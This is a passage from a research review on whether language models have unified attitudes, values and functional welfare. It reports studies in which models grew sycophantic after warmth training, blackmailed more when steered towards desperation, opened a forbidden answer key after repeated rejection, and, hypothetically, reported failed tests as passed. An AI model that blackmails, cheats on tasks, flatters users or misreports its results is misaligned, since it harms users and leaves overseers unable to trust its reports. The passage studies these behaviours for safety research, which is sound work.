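| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 4% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15% | 4% | 4.0 |

The "incapable" and "capable" versions were about equally accurate when they had to answer, so the "incapable" versions had not lost the knowledge. They also had not copied "I don't know" from their training data, where it appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies. However, the ratios compare two trained versions, so part of the difference could come from the "capable" version being unusually willing to answer.

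The training thus changed what the models would say much more than it changed their knowledge. Models trained on "worthless" were also less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on "worthy". Wu and colleagues had predicted both effects, which held in all five sets of trained models. But many of the 17 kinds of behaviour they measured changed with general valence instead of the specific belief. Training on "unlovable" had no clear effect of its own.

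It is also unclear whether the models learned something about themselves. A model trained on its own "incapable" reactions changed its judgements of a stranger called Jordan by nearly as much as its judgements of itself, which looks more like a view of people in general than low self-esteem. But the speaker made some difference. In Llama, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies and 16.5 when they appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam. So models can treat their own words differently from someone else's, at least during training, which is what Cummins and Lehr disagreed about.

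Persona prompts reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, even though they did not produce the same structure in the questionnaire. These effects therefore do not require lasting training. A model prompted with a description of someone who gives up easily can predict that this person will give up.

### Does a warmer tone make models less accurate?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that a model's tone towards a user is linked in practice to what it says about the world. Developers often treat warmth as a matter of style because tone could in principle change on its own.

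Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, and told it to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten replies. On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the original models. The largest increase was in medicine, at 8.6 points.

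The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. When users stated a wrong answer that they believed, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so training on new replies alone probably did not cause the errors. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Asking a model to be warm in the system prompt sometimes had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

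The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Most of them therefore seem to have kept their knowledge but become less likely to express it in conversation. Errors also rose on questions where the user had not suggested an answer, so pleasing the user cannot be the whole explanation. Applying a truth probe before and after training would help show whether the models still represented their wrong answers as false.

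Warmth is also a different kind of feeling from the affective component of an attitude, since it was directed at the user and the errors were about other things. Similarly, a doctor who is very keen to comfort a patient might play down a diagnosis out of affection for the patient rather than any feeling about the illness.

### Components can be distinct and still change together

Persuasion also affects people unevenly. In the lemphur experiment, messages worked best when they matched the basis of the attitude. In the pen experiment, a good mood changed the thoughts of only some people.

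The training studies on models did not vary what an attitude was based on, so they cannot show whether models have the same pattern. A closer comparison would be to train some copies of a model to like an invented animal through facts and others through moving stories, and then train each copy on either damaging facts or upsetting stories. If the model kept only one overall evaluation of the animal, each kind of negative training should lower it about equally in both kinds of copy.

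When training on one component changes another, the two are causally coupled under that training, but this does not show that they are the same thing. Suppose a model's expressed feeling is *F* = *s* + *f* and its stated belief is *B* = *s* + *b*, where *s* is a parameter that affects both, and *f* and *b* each affect only one. If training raises *F* by 1 with the smallest possible change to the parameters, *s* and *f* each rise by 1/2. *B* therefore also rises by 1/2, even though the training targeted only *F*.

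The same model can also change its feeling alone. If the training data require *F* to rise by 1 and *B* to stay the same, the smallest sufficient change raises *s* by 1/3 and *f* by 2/3 and lowers *b* by 1/3. Whether the components move together therefore depends on the training data as well as the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues changed how much a model praised users with little effect on how often it agreed with them, while Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training increased agreement with users' mistakes. These results are compatible because training can change both praise and agreement even if the model represents them along separate internal directions.

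The coupling in these studies may come from the models' training text. People who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other, and people who think they are incapable often say they don't know. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. If a model trained this way became warmer without making more mistakes, its tone and accuracy could be changed separately, even though ordinary warmth training changes both.

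## Should a model's values be treated as unified dispositions?

Someone who says that a model values honesty usually means that one underlying tendency explains why the model says it values honesty, judges other people's lies harshly, and tells the truth itself. Such a tendency would also help people predict what the model will do in new situations. If a model admits its mistakes to customers because it values honesty, its developer can expect it to admit a failed safety test too, even if nobody has checked.

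The evidence is mixed. Models' stated values and traits often predict their behaviour poorly, but in the strongest models a single degree of belief explains both what they say about a fact and what they decide to do. How strongly these results count against treating values as unified depends on what it means to have a value, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Values as a way to predict behaviour

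Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour would be rational for something that had them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its actions in a simulated world. Its initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent acted in complex ways that tended to bring the party about. Interpretationists would say that the agent wants the party if it robustly behaves this way.

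Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this view to ChatGPT. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that each instance of the model tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues whatever goals its prompt specifies. They attribute these desires because doing so is a simple and effective way to predict its behaviour. The argument requires no view about consciousness. Smolin and Wilder defend talk of models' beliefs on similar terms, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models believe anything.

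Simplicity matters because any behaviour fits some set of values if the list of exceptions is long enough. Suppose a model tells the truth in 90 of 100 situations. "It values honesty" correctly predicts those 90. If all ten lies occur when the model has failed at a task, "It values honesty but hides its failures" predicts all 100, and also predicts what the model will do the next time it fails. But if the lies follow no pattern and change whenever someone rewords the prompts, a list of the ten exceptions would fit all 100 situations without helping to predict new ones.

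In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers makes the weaker claim that models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that people can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they really do. He admits that very simple systems can have such states, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that telling a model to play a villain instantly inverts its quasi-beliefs, so they are better called predictions that depend on the context. This overstates how much a prompt changes, at least for factual beliefs, because models playing historical figures still represented most of those figures' mistaken beliefs as false.

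### Partial and mixed attitudes

Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and think in certain ways. A person can have some of these dispositions without the others. In one of his examples, a professor called Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but she is surprised when a Black student says something insightful. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no simple answer to whether Juliet really believes what she argues, and that it is best to describe how she argues, reacts and behaves without ruling either way.

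Edouard Machery argues that attitudes are traits, like courage. How bravely someone acts depends on their fear, confidence, sense of duty and much else, and these need not be closely related. In his view, a questionnaire and the Implicit Association Test measure different things that contribute to one attitude to a group, not two separate attitudes, so their weak correlation is unsurprising.

If Schwitzgebel and Machery are right, a mismatch between components does not refute a disposition. A model that praises honesty, criticises liars and sometimes hides its failures may value honesty to some extent, as many people do. This view risks making it impossible to test whether a model has a value. One way to keep the claim testable is to require that the model's average behaviour in one set of situations predict its average in another. If a model's average honesty across a hundred varied situations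 does not predict its average across another hundred, the model has no general trait of honesty, however often it tells the truth in particular settings.

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that the beliefs people attribute to each other in everyday life can exist without the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and vice versa. He compares this to the mismatch between perceived colours and the physical properties of coloured objects. If the same is true of values, a model might reliably act as if it valued honesty without having any single internal direction for honesty, or have such a direction without behaving honestly. Finding separate activation directions for "good" and "true" would not settle whether the model has a unified value.

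### Whose values are they?

So far, "the model" has meant whatever has the values. But the same model can respond as a helpful assistant in one conversation and a sadist in another, and no simple set of values predicts both. Chalmers therefore argues that people talk to a thread, the series of computations that carries one conversation forward. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar candidate, the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whichever computers run it.

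Beckmann and Butlin base their case on the information a model stores as it processes each token, which it can retrieve when it processes later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 separate links to the first hundred tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. They use this to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that the lasting character in a conversation is an illusion because little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Keeling and Street also argue against Birch's view that such characters are only projections in the user's mind, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026).

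A small experiment supports the idea that these links help to maintain a persona. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claims to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but edited what the model had stored about its own earlier replies, shifting it towards the Assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always a "language model".

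Beckmann and Butlin also consider two views that attribute minds to personas. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins when the persona changes partway through a conversation. A difficulty is that the new persona can still draw on everything the model stored under the old one. On the model-persona view, every conversation with the same persona in the same model involves the same mind, even though the conversations share no memories. This view requires personas to be distinct regions in the model's activations, with boundaries between them, but the evidence for this is limited. In a study of 275 roles, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, but Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. Even a small number of dimensions does not by itself show that there are boundaries.

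The choice between these views changes what a values study measures. Researchers often give a model a questionnaire in one conversation and test its conduct in another. If values belong to virtual instances, the two tests examine different minds. On the model-persona view, they examine the same mind, as long as both conversations involve the same persona. But anyone who attributes values to personas needs a way to identify a persona without relying on its values, because otherwise they could attribute any lie by an otherwise honest model to a new persona.

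### Is it all role-play?

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. In their example, the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a language model may never choose an object. If the user asks it to reveal the answer several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. By analogy, a model that sounds honest may have no commitment to honesty beyond what it has already said.

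In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) draws on Wittgenstein to examine whether it could ever make sense to call language-model agents conscious, given that their behaviour may be "merely" role-play. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the firmer position that personas are fictional characters that models generate. It argues that this view explains why talk of a persona's beliefs and desires is useful, without having to explain how training could give a persona real mental states.

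Some evidence suggests that models can commit to something in advance. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. A feature for the line's final word, "rabbit", was active before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to it. But planning one line of verse is very different from being committed to honesty across months of use.

The table shows how the four positions would interpret a model that praises honesty and then lies about a failed task.

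| Position | One persona, one conversation | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | A narrower value, or none if the lies follow no pattern | Whatever attribution predicts best |
| Dispositional accounts | A partial or mixed attitude | One mixed disposition, if it belongs to the model |
| Persona views | A conflict in one mind | Two sets of values, so no conflict |
| Role-play | An inconsistent character | Two characters |

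Dissociations alone are not enough to choose between these positions, because each position is compatible with both kinds of dissociation. For instance, a novelist can write a hypocrite as easily as an honest person, so even a conflict within one persona is compatible with role-play.

### Two attitudes or two prompts?

A conflict between attitudes is easiest to recognise when someone judges that they should not have the attitude they have. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) considers this kind of conflict in beliefs. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence does not justify that belief. In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly concludes that a program has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified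 but continues to believe it.

A language model could easily appear to be in this state. It might write that the software has a flaw and then, when asked about its evidence, that its analysis does not support that conclusion. Agolli points out that this could happen simply because the model received two different prompts. The conclusion counts as a belief only if it guides the agent's further reasoning and actions, and the doubt counts as a judgement about that belief only if it affects what the agent does about it, such as whether it asks someone to check the result.

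Agolli also proposes a double dissociation. Researchers would change an internal signal, such as the model's confidence, and test whether the only effect is on whether the model keeps its conclusion. They would then vary the evaluator's track record and test whether the only effect is on the model's assessment of that conclusion. Both results together would be good evidence that the two states have separate grounds, but they would not show that both states belong to one agent. Two chatbots in separate conversations could produce the same pattern if one defended a conclusion and the other assessed it. Evidence for a single agent has to come from how the two states work together in one continuing task.

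Most of the known gaps between models' stated values and their conduct do not meet this standard, because the statement and the action come from separate prompts. A clearer case would be an agent that writes in its plan that it must report failed tests, uses this as a reason to run them carefully, and then reports a failed test as passed. Its commitment would have guided how it ran the tests but not how it reported the result, which is much closer to weakness of will in people.

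Agolli uses an invented example to show why removing such conflicts through training can backfire. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, 100 by sound reasoning and 900 by unsound reasoning, and receives a warning about every one. It keeps a conclusion only when an internal signal is present, which happens in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones. If each sound conclusion it keeps earns a point and each unsound one loses a point, the agent scores 50.

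The agent's self-assessment cannot use this signal and relies on a different clue. It is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it does worse when the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, because the agent keeps a conclusion only when it has some sign that the reasoning was sound. This happens in 101 cases, and the conclusion is sound in 57 of them. Forcing the agent to follow its self-assessment would remove those 57 sound conclusions along with 44 unsound ones, and lower the score to 37.

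Rewarding the agent for agreement would not solve the problem either, because the self-assessment could learn to approve whatever the agent keeps. Training that rewards a match between stated values and conduct would have the same flaw, since a model that lies could earn the reward by becoming honest or by no longer claiming to value honesty. Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown that a current model has the kind of signal the example requires, but the point about rewarding agreement does not depend on such a signal existing.

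### What a values questionnaire can show

Questionnaires can detect consistent differences in what models say. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models 18 questions about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (having intentions and not being just a machine). On average, the models scored lower than people on all four scales, and their answers varied little when the researchers repeated the test.

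Post-training may be partly responsible. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B was within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", while the post-trained version was significantly lower on all three. The two versions did not differ on "enticing", so a general tendency to pick lower numbers probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues say that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps explain and predict the model's behaviour. By that definition, the questionnaire alone cannot establish that Llama believes the world is dangerous. Someone would have to show that Llama's answers also predict other behaviour, such as whether it advises a user to trust a stranger.

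In the study, a prompt about mindfulness and "boundless care" made models describe the world as safer and respond more safely to dangerous requests. But the prompt could have caused both changes directly, so the result does not show that a change in belief improved the models' behaviour.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared Claude models' stated preferences with their choices. They asked the models what they would most like to discuss, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room held messages about the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. In some conditions, entering rooms or reading messages came with costs or rewards. Stated preferences and choices correlated reliably, but more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. The models' answers to a separate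 wellbeing questionnaire changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning.

The agreement between the two measures in the first experiment is better evidence of a stable preference than either alone. Tagliabue and Dung are still uncertain whether they measured welfare, partly because it is unclear whether these models can have welfare. For safety, a developer who wants to know whether a model will report a failed test should put it in situations where tests fail, since a questionnaire mainly shows how it will talk about honesty.

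### Functional welfare as a safety concern

People who are desperate or demoralised sometimes cut corners even though their values have not changed. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that models have similar states and that safety researchers should measure them, whatever the moral status of models. They define a model's functional welfare, relative to some of its goals, as the welfare-like dispositions and behaviours that vary with how well the model represents itself as doing at those goals. A model that gets more agitated and gives up more easily as it represents its work as failing would have low functional welfare.

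Some researchers argue that goals alone cannot explain some bad behaviour. Steering Claude towards "desperate" made it blackmail far more often, and they say this did not change its goals or its understanding of the situation. In another study they cite, models made harmful choices in at most 4% of trials, but in 25% to 75% when researchers steered them along a "pain" direction. This happened even when the harmful option offered the models nothing, and a fear vector of the same size had no such effect. The claim about Claude's goals is an assumption, though, because the steering may also have changed its moral judgement.

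Jhaveri and colleagues also looked for such effects without steering. They rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers up to seven times, whether or not the answers were right, and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% of the time after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

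The model may misbehave for a reason other than frustration. Seven rejections are also evidence that its own methods are not working, which makes the answer key more useful for finishing the task. But probes for frustration and desperation, which the researchers had trained on other material, predicted misbehaviour even after adjusting for the number of rejections. A rise of one standard deviation in either reading multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. Steering towards desperation did not increase misbehaviour, although the steering was weak. Rejection did not make the model worse at a separate task of correcting arithmetic.

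The measures of Gemma's state often disagreed. The probes predicted misbehaviour, but a judge model's ratings of how frustrated the replies sounded did not. Compared with matched control conversations, the judge's ratings rose most when users rejected the answers to ordinary requests, while the desperation probe's readings rose most when a user was in crisis. After a final neutral message, the replies no longer sounded frustrated, but Gemma still reported more negative feelings on a questionnaire. A welfare assessor would therefore conclude that Gemma had recovered if they relied on tone, but not if they relied on the questionnaire.

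Such disagreements matter because of an objection that Jhaveri and colleagues attribute to Xiao and others. Developers both train the model and choose the indicators of its welfare, so they can produce or suppress the evidence, and nothing outside those indicators would reveal the mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare exists only to the extent that it explains behaviour, and researchers can check whether it does. This is a good answer for safety, but it leaves open whether anything is good or bad for the model itself. It also means that low functional welfare cannot explain misbehaviour if misbehaviour is part of its definition. The probe results avoid this circularity because the researchers took the readings before the misbehaviour.

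### Training that changes more than tone

If a model can be frustrated in this functional sense, training it to be cheerful is an obvious remedy, but it could have side effects. In earlier experiments, training models to sound warm made them less accurate, and training them on brief reactions changed how they described themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues compared five kinds of training, and the table shows how each trained version of Gemma differed from the original. The first two results come from conversations in which users had already rejected seven answers. The last shows how often the model repaired a mistake the researchers had inserted into its mathematical reasoning.

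| Training | Judged frustration (0 to 10) | Misbehaviour (percentage points) | Mistakes repaired (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, with practice at finding errors | −1.5 | −19 | +3 to +6 |
| Neutral solutions, with practice at finding errors | −0.7 | −16 | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −0.8 | −12 | −2 to −3 |
| Joyful persona | −2.0 | −29 | −5 |
| Documents presenting failure in a positive light | −1.2 | −39 | −23 |

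The joyful persona gave the best results on frustration and the documents gave the best results on misbehaviour, but these two kinds of training did the most damage to the model's ability to correct mistakes. Choosing a kind of training by either measure alone would miss that damage. In a separate test, the joyful version caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original, possibly because a character who is happy whatever happens has less reason to look for mistakes. The experiment did not test this explanation.

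The figures come from a single model, and the researchers ran the last two kinds of training only once. Most of the fall in misbehaviour also occurred after neutral conversations, so better handling of rejection was not the main cause. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend keeping functional welfare within a range where the model behaves well, rather than maximising it. They also recommend testing models after a history of successes and failures, because an evaluation that always starts a new conversation would miss misbehaviour that appears only after repeated failure.
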